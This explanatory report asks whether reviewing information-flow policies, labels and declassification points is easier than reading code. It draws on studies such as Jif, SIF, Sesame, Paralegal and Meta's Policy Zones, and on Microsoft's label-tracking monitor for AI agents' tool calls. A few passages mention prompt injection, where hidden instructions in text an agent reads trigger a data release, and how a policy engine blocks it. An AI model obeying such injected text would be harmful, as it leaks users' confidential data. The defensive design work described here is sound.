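# Whether reviewing information-flow policies and labels is easier than reviewing code

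## What does a reviewer read when a system enforces information-flow rules?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it takes effect. Reviewers look for ordinary bugs and for security faults, such as a line that copies a password into a log file or one that lets a stranger's text determine where a payment goes. Information-flow control automates part of the security work. People attach labels to data and write a policy on where data with each label may go, and a checker blocks every flow that the policy forbids, including flows of data derived from the original. To find out whether a secret can leak, a reviewer can in principle read the labels, the policy and the checker, and skip most of the code.

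That prospect matters more now that AI writes code faster than people can read it. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported figures from the AI company Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. According to the filing, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic did not define a contribution in the filing, so the 45-fold figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses a narrower count and reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic adds that lines of code overstate productivity. They are a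 fairer measure of how much reviewers have to read, since that includes the superfluous lines. The company also reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

The same pressure exists outside the AI companies. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, report, citing GitHub, that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests (changes proposed for review and merging) a month in June 2026. They also cite a comparison by Faros AI, a developer-analytics vendor, of 22,000 developers during their organisations' periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. From the lowest to the highest, the median time a change spent in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Treude and Baltes warn that recorded merges without review could rise merely because reviewing has moved into conversations with agents, which the records don't capture.

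There is also evidence in the other direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. But for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had invoked the agent, and the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. So people still read AI-written code, though changes seem to wait longer for review.

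### A small program and its labels

Suppose a clinic runs this program every evening. It files the day's laboratory results together with comments visitors left on the clinic's website, and publishes the number of flu cases.

```
1  results = read_lab()            // source: secret, trusted
2  comment = read_web_form()       // source: public, untrusted
3  record  = results + comment
4  archive(record)                 // sink: accepts secret, untrusted
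5  publish(results)                // sink: accepts public, trusted
6  n       = declassify(count(results, "flu"))
7  publish(n)
```

Lines 1 and 2 are sources, the points where data enters. The functions `archive` and `publish` are sinks, the points where data leaves or causes an outside effect. Each label has two parts. Confidentiality (public or secret) marks who may learn the data, and integrity (trusted or untrusted) marks how much to rely on it. The clinic wants no secrets or strangers' text on its website, so `publish` accepts only data that is both public and trusted.

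In 1976, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the standard way to organise such labels. Her lattice model has a set of security classes, a relation that defines which classes data may flow between and in which direction, and an operator that gives the class of combined data. For the clinic, data labelled ℓ₁ may flow to label ℓ₂, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, when the move does not make secret data public or untrusted data trusted.

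| Label of the data | Labels it may flow to |
|---|---|
| public, trusted | all four |
| public, untrusted | public, untrusted; secret, untrusted |
| secret, trusted | secret, trusted; secret, untrusted |
| secret, untrusted | secret, untrusted only |

The ordering ranks data by how restricted its use is. Untrusted data sits higher than trusted data because there are fewer things a program may safely do with untrusted data.

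When a program combines data, the result takes the join of the labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Line 3 combines a secret, trusted value with a public, untrusted one. The resulting record contains both secrets and a stranger's text, so its label is secret, untrusted. Line 4 is allowed to send the record to an archive that accepts exactly that label, but the checker blocks line 5, which sends secret results to a sink that accepts only public data.

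Both of those are explicit flows, where an operation moves the data directly. Askarov and Sabelfeld, in a 2005 case study of an online poker program, use a broader definition: information flows from x to y whenever the value of x affects the value of y. That takes in implicit flows, which run through the choice of what to execute. Suppose someone replaced line 5 with this:

```
if count(results, "flu") > 0 then publish("Please wear a mask")
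```

The message is a harmless constant, but its appearance on the website reveals that somebody tested positive. To catch this, checkers keep a label for the current point in the program, called the program-counter label or pc, which records what information led execution there. Inside the branch the pc is secret. The rule for storing an expression e in a variable x is then

ℓₑ ⊔ pc ⊑ ℓₓ

where ℓₑ and ℓₓ are the labels of e and x, and a sink works like a variable with a fixed label. The constant passes on its own account, but its join with the pc is secret, so the checker rejects the line. Even a crash can carry information in this way. Jif, the extension of Java in which Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote their program, rejects a method that divides by a secret number without handling the error, because an observer who sees the failure learns that the number was zero.

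These rules guarantee noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs cannot change what an observer of public outputs sees. Chong states this as a theorem about a small teaching language in the Harvard lecture slides *Language-Based Security*. If a program passes the checker and runs from two starting states that agree on everything an observer at label ℓ may see, and both runs finish, then the final states also agree on everything that observer may see. In the clinic's case, changing the lab results but not the comment would leave the website unchanged.

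This guarantee has two limits for anyone who relies on it instead of reading the code. The theorem compares only runs that finish, and it does not cover how long they take. Askarov and Sabelfeld likewise exclude leaks through timing, power consumption and caches from their threat model. Noninterference also does not show whether the program is correct, so a program can satisfy every flow rule even if `count` misses every tenth case.

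### Declared exceptions

Strict noninterference would forbid the clinic from publishing its flu count, because the count depends on secret results. Most useful programs need to release some information that depends on secrets. Line 6 does this by declassification, a deliberate exception that releases confidential data to a less restricted label. It changes the count's label from "secret, trusted" to "public, trusted", so line 7 may publish it. The noninterference guarantee now covers everything except what passes through line 6.

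Languages put conditions on such exceptions. In Jif, code can weaken a label only if it holds the authority of the data's owner. Chong's rule for a lattice like the clinic's requires that the released data be trusted, that its integrity stay the same, and that no untrusted data have influenced the decision to release. If line 6 were inside `if comment == "show me"`, the checker would reject it, because a stranger would control whether the release happens. This protection, usually called robust declassification, restricts who can cause a release but does not determine whether a count of flu cases is appropriate to publish.

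Endorsement, the corresponding exception for integrity, treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. If the clinic wanted to print visitors' comments on its website, `publish(comment)` would fail, since the comment is public but untrusted. A programmer could strip out links and abuse and then endorse what remains. Someone would have to judge whether the stripping is good enough, because the checker doesn't check that either.

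### Checking before the program runs or while it runs

A static checker examines the program before anyone runs it. In Jif, for example, labels are part of the types of variables and methods, and the compiler rejects a program with a forbidden flow, so line 5 would never reach the clinic. A run-time monitor attaches labels to data during execution and intervenes when a forbidden flow is about to happen, so line 5 would fail only during the evening run. Hybrid designs combine static checking with run-time monitoring.

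A monitor needs no annotations in the program text, which makes it attractive for AI agents, because nobody writes their steps in advance. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a monitor for agents that call tools, which are outside functions such as sending a message or reading a file. Every piece of data the agent takes in carries a label, and each result gets the join of its inputs' labels. Before each tool call, a policy engine allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

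Checkers also differ in how finely they label data. Chong distinguishes fine-grained mechanisms, which label individual values, from coarse-grained ones, which label a whole container such as a process. Microsoft's experimental checker for GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, is fairly coarse because it keeps one label for the agent's entire context and updates it whenever a tool returns a result. If an agent did the clinic's evening job under that scheme, its context would be labeled secret, untrusted after line 2. A monitor that applied the clinic's rule for `publish` would then stop the agent from publishing even a fixed greeting. Coarse labels leave less for a reviewer to inspect, but they make blocked work more likely as restrictions build up, a problem called label creep.

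Four labels are also few for a real system. In Microsoft's design, confidentiality can be a list of permitted readers, and the join of two lists is their intersection. If an agent reads one email open to Alex and Priya and another open to Alex and Marco, only Alex may see its reply, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without approval. Jif's labels name an owner as well as readers, and an owner always counts as a reader. Even someone who knows this rule needs a moment to work out that only Alice may read data labeled `{Bob:Alice;Alice:Carol;}`. Bob's policy permits Bob and Alice, Alice's policy permits Alice and Carol, and Alice is the only person on both lists.

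### The five things left to read

Whatever the design, a reviewer still has to read the policy, the labels at sources and sinks, the library signatures, the release points, and the checker with its runtime.

The policy is often short. Microsoft prints one for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. If the agent's context is trusted, the policy allows the message. If not, the policy fetches the channel's list of members, allows the message when all of them may read the content, and otherwise asks a person. The order of these rules matters because, in a trusted context, the message is allowed even if some members are not permitted to read the content. This order is right for Microsoft's purpose, robust declassification, which prevents a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in text that the agent reads) from triggering a release. An organisation that also worries about careless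 employees might want a different order, and only someone who knows the organisation can judge which order it needs.

Reviewing labels at sources and sinks takes the same sort of knowledge. The checker can work out the label of `record` on line 3, and if a programmer labels a variable in the middle of the program too low, the checker rejects the assignment to it. But nothing in the program can show whether `read_lab` returns secrets. Microsoft and GitHub labelled files and issues from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. That is a sensible default, but a reviewer might still ask whether a private repository should count as trusted if staff paste customers' bug reports into it.

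Library signatures cover code that the checker does not inspect. The clinic's `count` comes from an outside statistics library, and its signature declares that the result carries the label of the data it counts. If the signature declared the result public instead, a programmer could publish the count without a declassification, and the checker would accept it. Askarov and Sabelfeld had to write signatures for the Java library classes that their poker program used. They found signatures simpler to write than Jif programs, but easy to misuse. In Microsoft's gateway, which adds labels to tools that lack them, each tool on a new server needs a description of its output, a policy, and a Python function that carries labels from arguments to results. Developers can skip the function by assuming that every argument flows into every result, which is safe but tends to raise labels.

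Release points are the places in the code where declassification or endorsement happens. A reviewer can find them by searching for the keyword, which is easier than hunting for leaks in ordinary code. Judging them takes longer. For example, if the clinic has tested only one patient that evening, the count on line 6 discloses that patient's result. To notice this, the reviewer has to read the code that computes the released value and consider the data it runs on.

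The last item is the machinery, usually called the trusted computing base, which is everything whose failure can break the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, which is the component that permits or rejects each action. If a system uses information-flow control, the labels and the machinery that propagates them also belong in the trusted computing base. The AI model does not, because the paper's position is that security should hold whatever the model proposes. The paper also notes that correct enforcement of a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its users intended, a caveat that applies to all five items.

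### Adding up the reading

A simple sum keeps track of how much material this is. For one application, let

B = T/k + P + L + D

where

- B is the review burden, in lines or any other unit of text;
- T is the size of the trusted checker and runtime, and k is the number of applications that share them;
- P is the size of the policy;
- L is the size of the labels at sources and sinks, together with the library signatures;
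- D is the size of the release-point code, including the code that computes what each point releases.

In an invented example, 60 applications share a checker and runtime of 30,000 lines, and one of them has a policy of 150 lines, labels and signatures of 650, and release-point code of 700. For that application, which might have 100,000 lines in total, B is 500 + 150 + 650 + 700, or 2,000 lines. If it were the only application using the checker, B would be 31,500. If AI agents expanded the application to a million lines, T/k would stay the same, and P might too. If L and D grew in proportion to the code, B would be 14,150 lines, which is still a small fraction of the application but about seven times the earlier reading. If L and D barely grew, the reviewer would have little more to read than before. Most of the disagreement about whether information-flow control can substitute for reading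 code is about the values of L and D, which have to be measured in working systems.

Dividing T by k assumes that one competent review of the checker is enough for all its users, which is reasonable only while they all run the same version. More importantly, B measures how much there is to read, not how difficult it is. A line of policy that can govern every message an organisation sends counts the same as a line of code that only formats a date. It is also fair to compare reading labels only with reading code for leaks and untrusted influence, since that is the part of code review it could replace. People would still need to read code to find other kinds of bugs and to learn how a system works.

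In that comparison, "easier" can mean four things. The simplest is amount, or whether B is much smaller than the code that someone would otherwise have to read. The second is rate of change, because a short policy that changes every day can need more attention over a year than a long one that never changes. When the clinic adds a sink, such as a feed to the health ministry, someone has to reconsider every kind of data that could reach it.

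Mistakes in a short policy are not necessarily easy to notice. If `publish` were labeled "secret" when it should be "public", the error would be one word in a file full of similar words, and the line would not look wrong. Someone reviewing the code would at least see `publish(results)` and might question the call.

Under enforcement, missing a wrong label can do more harm than missing a mistake in the code. If a programmer or an AI agent writes line 5 by accident, it does little harm because the checker stops it. But a wrong label on `read_lab` will make the checker let leaks through in every program that reads laboratory results with that function.

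## How much application code still needs human reading?

A 2005 study of a poker program and a 2024 study of four web applications counted much of what a reviewer has to read under information-flow control. In both, the researchers concluded that people need to inspect only a small part of the code. However, their counts omit quite a lot, and including the missing parts changes the answer.

### Fourteen release points in a poker program

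Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote a poker program in Jif that has about 4,500 lines. To their knowledge, it was then the largest program in any language that puts flow labels into its types. The earlier ones they knew of had 500 and 800 lines. The program lets two people play over a network without a trusted dealer. Each player shuffles the deck with a secret permutation (a reordering of the cards) and encrypts cards with a secret key. After the game, they reveal their keys and permutations so that each can check whether the other cheated.

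Askarov and Sabelfeld labelled the encryption key, the signing key, the player's hand and the permutation as secret. Without declassification, a player could then send the opponent almost nothing, since even an encrypted card derives from secret data. To make the game playable, they put 14 declassifications, which fall into four groups, in the program's main class. They argue that the manual security analysis then consists of inspecting and justifying those statements.

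| What the program releases | Release points | Why the release is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The public signature key and a public parameter of the encryption | 2 | The data is public by nature, but the program stores it together with a secret |
| Signatures, encrypted cards and other protocol data | 8 | The cryptography hides the secrets used to compute them |
| A flag showing whether the program decrypted a card successfully | 1 | The opponent learns only that the step succeeded or failed |
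| The secret encryption key and the permutation | 3 | The game is over |

Fourteen statements are about 0.3% of the program, but the amount of reading each one requires varies a great deal. For the public key, a reviewer reads a few lines to confirm that the program copies out only the public half of the key pair. For an encrypted card, the reviewer has to trust the encryption. Askarov and Sabelfeld call these releases safe to the extent that one trusts the underlying protocol, and Jif does not check that the code implements the protocol properly. The compiler would also accept code that declassified the card before encrypting it, provided the code held the player's authority.

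The last group caused the most trouble because those releases, which are correct at the end of a game, would be disastrous in the middle of one. Jif's rule for declassification requires only that the code have the owner's authority, regardless of when the release happens. The function that coordinates the game has the player's authority throughout, so the compiler would accept the same release before the first deal.

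Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore enforced the timing by hand with what they call a seal, a true-or-false flag that starts closed and can open only once. The methods that release the key and the permutation open the seal, and the methods that play the game check it first and stop with an error if it is open. If a bug released the key early, the program would halt at the next card draw, but only after declassifying the key. The compiler does not require anyone to use the seal, so a reviewer has to confirm through ordinary code review that every method that should check it does so.

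A library signature can remove a release point, as with the clinic's `count`. Askarov and Sabelfeld describe a signature for the key generator that declares the public key public from the start, so the program no longer has to declassify it. A project can therefore reduce its number of release points by moving the judgement into a signature, where a reviewer may be less likely to look for it. Signatures can also be wrong, as one of those that came with Jif was.

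One graduate student wrote all three versions of the program. The plain Java version took about 60 hours. Adding labels to it for the first Jif version took 150, two and a half times as long. A second Jif version, which runs on separate machines, took 80, including some time on communication between the machines that any language would have required. These figures exclude the time to learn Jif. Jif did expose leaks in the Java version that ran through error messages. The study doesn't report how long a second person would need to review the result.

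### Labels on a quarter of the lines

The poker study does not report how many lines carry labels. Chong, Vikram and Myers counted them in *SIF* (2007) for two applications they built with SIF, a framework for web applications written in a later version of Jif. One is a shared calendar, and the other is a messaging system in which some messages need a reviewer's approval before delivery. Together with the user-management library they share, the applications contain 4,029 lines, of which 1,003 (25%) carry label annotations.

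A security reviewer doesn't have to judge all 1,003, because the compiler checks most labels in the middle of a program. The annotations mainly burden the programmer. Chong and his co-authors sometimes had to change a method's declaration several times as they discovered flows they had not considered when they designed it. The reviewer does have to trust the 960 lines of library signatures that come with SIF, but all SIF applications share those.

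The same study shows how much the number of exceptions depends on what is counted. The code contains 180 annotations that declassify or endorse data. Chong and colleagues group these into 39 "functional downgrades", each serving one purpose, because releasing a data structure can take a separate annotation for every field. They attribute 12 of the 39 to what the application has to do, such as telling a user that a password was wrong, and one to the compiler being too cautious. The other 26 resulted from a design choice. The programmers had labelled everything in the database as belonging to the application itself, so code needed an explicit exception each time it moved data in or out. They did this to limit which code can touch the database, and they acknowledge that different labels might have needed fewer exceptions. For a reviewer, this means that two thirds of the downgrades are routine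 and the 12 that deserve thought are mixed in with them.

Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel (2006), in *From languages to systems*, present an email client written in Jif as the first real-world application in a language of this kind. They found that Jif could express low-level security goals, but they needed additional tools, services and language extensions to formulate and enforce the application's policy. According to Chong and colleagues, the client also relied on mechanisms outside the application to manage and authenticate its users. A reviewer who read only the labels in such a program would miss part of the policy.

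### Sesame

*Sesame* (Dak Albab, Agvanian and colleagues, 2024) lists unfamiliar languages and complicated labels among the reasons information-flow control has not caught on. Its framework, also called Sesame, works with ordinary Rust, a widely used programming language whose compiler normally keeps code from reading the private parts of a data type. When an application gets sensitive data from its database or a web request, Sesame delivers the data in a policy container, which also holds the data's policy. The application can store the container or pass it around but can't look inside.

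The policy is itself a piece of Rust code. One of the four test applications, WebSubmit, collects students' homework. In simplified form, its policy for the database column of answers is:

```
allow release to context.email if it belongs to
    the student who wrote the answer,
    or an instructor,
    or a discussion leader for this lecture
```

The context describes where the data is about to go. When data reaches a sink that Sesame supports directly, such as a web page, Sesame fills in the context and runs the policy without help from the developer.

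Applications also have to compute with the data, and for that the developer writes a privacy region, a short block of code that receives the raw contents of a container. There are three kinds:

- In a **verified region**, an automatic analyser has followed the block and every function it calls, and has established that no data can escape except through the result. Sesame puts the result back into a container with the same policy. Composing the text of an email is a typical case.
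- A **sandboxed region** is for code that the analyser rejects but the developer believes to be harmless, such as a library that scrambles passwords. It runs in an isolated area of memory and cannot write to files or the network. This costs time: in WebSubmit, retraining a model that predicts grades took 55% longer.
- A **critical region** may do anything, including sending data out through a library that Sesame does not support. A person has to review it and sign it.

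Suppose WebSubmit emails a student a receipt that contains the submitted answer. The developer puts the recipient's address in the context and the call to the email library in a critical region. Sesame tests the address against the policy before the region runs, so the reviewer doesn't need to know who may see a homework answer. They check that the region sends the email to the address in the context and does nothing else with the answer, such as writing it to a log.

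The signature covers one exact version of the code. Sesame computes a hash (a short fingerprint) from the text of the region, the application functions it calls, and the version numbers of the outside libraries it depends on. The reviewer signs that hash. Every release build recomputes it, and if any of those things has changed, the signature no longer matches and the build fails until someone reviews the region again. Changes elsewhere in the application don't affect the signature, and neither do new comments or spacing. Renaming a variable does invalidate it, so some repeat reviews are unnecessary. This still improves on the poker program, where the compiler would accept a change to the value that reaches a declassification as long as the labels fitted.

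Sesame also makes most of the judgements simpler. *Practical Privacy via New Systems and Abstractions* (Dak Albab, 2025) separates deliberate exceptions to a policy from behaviour that obeys the policy but is too hard for the checker to analyse. Critical regions are by default for the second kind, because the policy has to approve the context first. A developer who wants to override the policy must use a separate command. Of the four applications, only Portfolio, a high-school admissions system, needed that command, to write a candidate's file to disk after encrypting it. A reviewer of the poker program had to decide at every release point whether the secret should be released at all, whereas in Sesame the policy already settles that for most critical regions.

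A Sesame policy can decide whether to release data because its rules are ordinary code, which can query the database and take circumstances into account. One of WebSubmit's policies allows average grades to be released only if they include at least *k* different students. A similar rule would have stopped the clinic in the earlier example from publishing a flu count based on a single patient. A Sesame policy could presumably also test whether a poker game had ended. But the reviewer then has to read the rule in the policy instead of at the release point, so the total amount of code to review should include the policy.

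### Adding in the policy code

Dak Albab and colleagues report that Sesame's automatic guarantees cover 95% of application code and that the remaining 5% needs manual review. The 5% comes from Portfolio, the largest of the four applications and the one with the highest share of code needing review. It includes the critical regions and the application's own functions that they call, but not the policies. Sesame's guarantee assumes that the policies are correct, which only human reading or testing can show.

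This report calculated the totals below by adding the size of the policies, which the study reports separately, to the number of critical regions multiplied by their average size. The calculation assumes that no line belongs to both a policy and a critical region.

| Application | All code (lines) | Policy code | Release-point code | Sum | Share of all code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat, a chat service | 1,100 | 118 | 0 | 118 | 11% |
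| Voltron, shared code editing for classes | 1,200 | 425 | 10 | 435 | 36% |
| Portfolio, school admissions | 6,700 | 305 | 336 | 641 | 10% |
| WebSubmit, homework submission | 2,200 | 373 | 33 | 406 | 18% |

Including the policies raises the share of code that needs human reading from 5% to about 10% in Portfolio and from under 1% to 36% in Voltron. Across all four applications, a reviewer has to read 1,600 of 11,200 lines, or 14%. YouChat, Voltron and WebSubmit have more policy code than release-point code, with more than ten times as much in Voltron and WebSubmit. The two amounts are close in Portfolio, which has 20 critical regions averaging 16.8 lines each. The published figure for review burden therefore omits most of what a reviewer has to read in three of the four applications.

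Voltron's share is so high because it is a small program with a complex hierarchy of user roles and six policies. Portfolio has more than five times as much code but only two policies. The choice of language also matters. Three of Voltron's policies came from Storm, an earlier system that uses a specialised version of Haskell, where they took 37 lines plus 17 lines of non-trivial type annotations. In Sesame, the functions that make the same decisions take 88 lines of Rust. Dak Albab and colleagues suggest that a small language made for policies could shorten these functions.

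The functions that decide whether to allow a release make up only 19% to 32% of the policy code. Counting only those functions lowers the shares to between 3% and 11%. Much of the rest is arguably routine, but it includes the code that fills in a policy's details, for example by copying the author's address from a database column. If it copied from the wrong column, the decision function would protect the answer for the wrong student. A reviewer can read this code quickly but can't skip it, so the fair figure is probably closer to the higher shares, which count all the policy code.

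The total is higher than this count, which includes only some of the lines that attach policies to data. In Portfolio, the developers changed nine data structures to attach policies and also had to name a policy wherever the program reads a cookie or a value from a web address. Data from sources that Sesame does not support arrives without a container, and the developers have to remember to wrap it. The count also excludes Sesame's own 12,000 lines, though one review of them could serve many applications.

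The study counts only code inside the application, and its largest omission is the outside libraries that critical regions often call. Dak Albab and colleagues suggest that large companies rely on their existing procedures for approving libraries, and that smaller projects decide how strictly to look at each library by its reputation and bug reports. The analyser's workload gives some idea of how much code a few short blocks can depend on. To examine the 55 regions in Portfolio that leak nothing, it analysed 774,624 functions in about 12 minutes. No person could read that much code, and nobody reads all the code beneath a critical region, so a reviewer who signs one is trusting the libraries it calls.

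Better tools could also bring the total down. Six of Portfolio's 20 critical regions leak nothing, but a person had to review them because they use an encryption library that the analyser could not handle and that would not run in the sandbox. If those six are of average size, a more compatible library would save about 100 lines of reading. Across the four applications, the analyser accepted 66 of the 80 regions that the researchers knew to be harmless and rejected all 18 that they knew to leak, which is a good result for a deliberately conservative tool.

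The other 86% of the code can still leak data. Dak Albab and colleagues assume that developers are honest but make mistakes, and code written to steal data could get around the containers. Sesame also exposes a small amount of information in ordinary use. Some pages in Portfolio and WebSubmit stop early when a user fills in a form incorrectly, and to allow this, Sesame exposes to code outside the regions whether the form was valid. A policy can forbid this disclosure, but then the developer has to restructure the page.

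### Compared with reading the original program

All these percentages are shares of the converted application, and converting an application to Sesame makes it longer. Voltron had about 500 lines before the conversion, so reading its 435 lines of policies and critical regions saves a reviewer very little compared with reading the whole original program. The savings are larger for YouChat, whose 118 lines are 15% of the original 800 or so, and for Portfolio, whose 641 lines are 13% of the original 5,100. WebSubmit gained new features before its conversion, so the same comparison would mean little.

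However, some of the policy code replaces checks that reviewers would otherwise have to read in the application. Dak Albab compared the Sesame version of WebSubmit with one in which developers enforce the same rules by hand, and found that everything in the policies' decision functions also appears in the hand-written version in some similar form. In that version, the checks are scattered through the pages that use the data, and some appear several times. Someone reviewing it for leaks would have to find the checks and read them.

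Reviewers would also have to notice when a check is missing. Dak Albab gives the example of a feature that lets discussion leaders read other students' answers. One page lists the lectures that a student leads, and a second shows the answers for a chosen lecture. A developer might reasonably assume that students reach the second page only through the first, and leave out the check there. Any student could then enter another lecture's number and read its answers. Each page looks sensible on its own, and the second contains no suspicious line. In the Sesame version, the developer can safely omit the check from the second page, because the policy on the answers column checks who is asking whenever an answer is about to leave the application.

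## Do policies and labels stay small as the code grows?

The largest of Sesame's four test applications has 6,700 lines, and the researchers measured each application only once. A reviewer of a growing system also needs to know how the policies and labels change as people or AI agents add code. Three quantities can grow: the possible labels, the written rules, and the places in the code or data that somebody has to label.

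The number of possible labels grows fastest, but it matters least because nobody writes them out. Where labels are lists of permitted readers, as in Microsoft's design, n users give 2ⁿ possible lists, since each user is either on a list or off it. Twenty users give more than a million lists, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The monitor computes the ones it needs, and a single rule can cover them all.

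The number of written rules depends on how people phrase the policy. If they list permissions separately for each program and each kind of data, they have to decide about every pair. Twenty programs and 30 kinds of data make 600 pairs, and each new program adds 30 more. With a lattice, someone labels the new program's sources and sinks, and the existing ordering determines which flows are allowed. This keeps the number of rules small, but the evidence is more mixed on whether the number of places that need labels stays small too.

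### Markers in eight applications

*Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) counts the labelled places in eight real Rust applications. The paper's tool, also called Paralegal, searches code for privacy bugs. It doesn't guarantee that a program without reported bugs is safe, but it divides the work much as information-flow control does. A privacy engineer writes a policy about categories such as "user data" in a restricted form of English. The application's developers then attach markers, which work like labels, to the functions, arguments, return values and data types that belong to each category. Paralegal checks the policy against a graph it builds of which values in the program depend on which others.

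One policy for Plume, a blogging program, requires that when a user deletes their account, every type of data marked as user data reaches a function marked as deleting it. The policy doesn't name any function or database table, so the researchers could use it, with different marker names, for mCaptcha, a service that helps websites keep out automated visitors.

They wrote 11 policies, one or two per application. In the table below, an entry point is a function where the analysis starts, such as one that handles a particular web request.

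| Application | Lines of code | Entry points analysed | Marked locations | Marked locations per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperswitch, payments | 198,900 | 3 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Lemmy, discussion forums | 31,400 | 72 | 145 | 4.6 |
| Plume, blogging | 21,400 | 1 | 7 | 0.3 |
| mCaptcha, website protection | 10,600 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Atomic, database | 9,600 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Freedit, discussion forum | 6,600 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
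| Contile, advertising | 4,900 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| WebSubmit, homework | 1,600 | 3 | 18 | 11 |

Hyperswitch is more than six times the size of Lemmy and has about a twentieth as many marked locations. One of its two policies allows the program to store a customer's card details only if the customer has agreed. The other allows it to show an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in plain text only once, to the user who creates it. Hyperswitch has a separate data type for card details, so a single marker on that type covers every variable that holds them.

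Lemmy's forum policy bars banned or deleted users from reading or writing anything, and bars everyone from writing to a deleted community. It applies to database accesses behind all 72 entry points, so the researchers had to mark where the program accesses the database and where it checks the user's status. That came to about two locations per entry point.

Adam and colleagues say that the number of marked locations was roughly proportional to the amount of code the policies covered. Hyperswitch and Contile support this. Hyperswitch is 40 times as large as Contile, but the policies for each cover between 1,300 and 1,500 lines of application code. Hyperswitch needs seven marked locations and Contile needs five.

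The figure for Hyperswitch is low partly because its two policies cover only card storage and API keys. They leave out most of what could go wrong in a payments system, such as one merchant seeing another's transactions. Someone who wanted to stop reading the code for leaks altogether would need more policies and probably many more markers.

How people write policies and code also makes a difference. Adam and colleagues first wrote policies by reading the source code, but these used more markers than necessary and were too closely tied to details of the program. Policies based on the documentation and visible features were clearer, shorter and easier to reuse. Markers were also easier to place in programs that had separate functions for deleting data or checking permissions. When that code was inside a larger function, the researchers had to move it into its own function before they could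 mark it.

### Replaying the history of Atomic

To see how much upkeep this takes, Adam and colleagues replayed 1,024 commits (recorded changes) to Atomic, from June 2021 to March 2024. They checked the 936 versions that compiled against the same policy and markers. The policy requires Atomic to check a user's permission before modifying the database. Early versions had a bug that let users grant themselves write access. Paralegal reported the bug in every version until the developers fixed it, and reported nothing afterwards.

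Only two of the 936 commits affected a marker, and none required a change to the policy. One of the two renamed a marked function, which needs no extra work if the marker sits next to the function in the source code. The other replaced a marked function with a new one that takes more arguments. The check failed in that case, so a developer who had forgotten to move the marker would have noticed the mistake.

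The code that Paralegal analysed for the policy changed far more. It averaged 907 lines, and 66 of the commits changed it, by an average of 60 lines each. Someone reading that code to confirm that the permission check still worked would have had to review 66 changes, or about 4,000 changed lines.

This is the best evidence that labels can stay stable while code changes, but it comes from one policy with four marked locations. Atomic's developers confirmed that the policy's intent stayed the same, so the replay measures how often code changes disturb a fixed policy, not how often a company changes what it wants the policy to be. Lemmy would have been a harder test, since any new entry point that reads or writes forum data may need its own markers.

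### Two policies that were wrong

A short policy can also be wrong. Two of the policies that Adam and colleagues wrote didn't match what the applications were supposed to do.

The researchers' first policy for Atomic required a permission check before every modification. Paralegal kept reporting a violation even after the developers had fixed the bug, because the researchers had missed a special case. When a user creates something new, Atomic gives it default permissions before running the check. This is harmless, but the documentation didn't make it clear. The researchers could have changed the policy to exempt all modifications that don't depend on data from the user. Instead, they moved the harmless step into its own function and marked that function as exempt. This kept the policy simple but added a declared exception to the code.

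The researchers misread the intentions of mCaptcha's developers. The service asks website owners for permission to gather performance statistics and share them with other installations, so the researchers wrote a policy that prohibited storing statistics without permission. The program violated this policy. The developers explained that they always collect the statistics and ask permission only to share them, and the program complied with a corrected policy. The conversation also led the developers to a real bug in which mCaptcha deleted all of a user's statistics when the user withdrew consent to sharing.

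Both policies were too strict, and the mistakes came to light because correct code failed the check and someone had to find out why. If the researchers had forgotten to require a permission check on some path, Paralegal would have reported nothing. Policies written from documentation seem to be shorter than those written from source code, but someone who knows the application still has to confirm that they are right.

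### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta uses information-flow control on a far larger scale. Its system, Policy Zones, enforces purpose limitation, the principle that a company may process data only for the purposes it has stated. Meta (2024) explains that engineers previously used checks in the code and lists of who could open each dataset. These needed frequent, exhaustive audits as the code changed, and became impractical once requirements spanned dozens of systems.

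In a later post, Meta describes how Policy Zones protects information about messages, such as when they were delivered. An engineer attaches the annotation `MESSAGING_DATA` to the component that logs this information, and a central configuration lists the purposes for which others may use the information. Any dataset computed from the log must carry the same annotation. If a query would write the results to a table without the annotation, Policy Zones blocks the query and shows the engineer possible fixes.

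The rule itself is short. Most of the work is in applying it to a system that already exists, which Meta divides into four steps:

1. Engineers find the data that the requirement covers. They read code, but rely heavily on a machine-learning classifier that suggests which datasets are relevant.
2. They trace where the data goes, using an automatically built map of which datasets feed which others.
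3. They repair each flow that breaks the rule. If the use is allowed, they annotate the destination. If it isn't, they block it. If the protected data never really reaches the destination, they reclassify the flow, which means recording that the annotation need not follow.
4. They switch from logging violations to blocking them, and keep monitoring.

Meta says that implementing and auditing some requirements may involve "hundreds or thousands of engineers". Integrating Policy Zones with the company's main systems took years. Early on, engineers struggled to work out how to annotate their data properly and had to clean up afterwards. Meta then built tools to guide them through the steps. It says these tools reduced the effort by orders of magnitude, but doesn't give hours or annotation counts.

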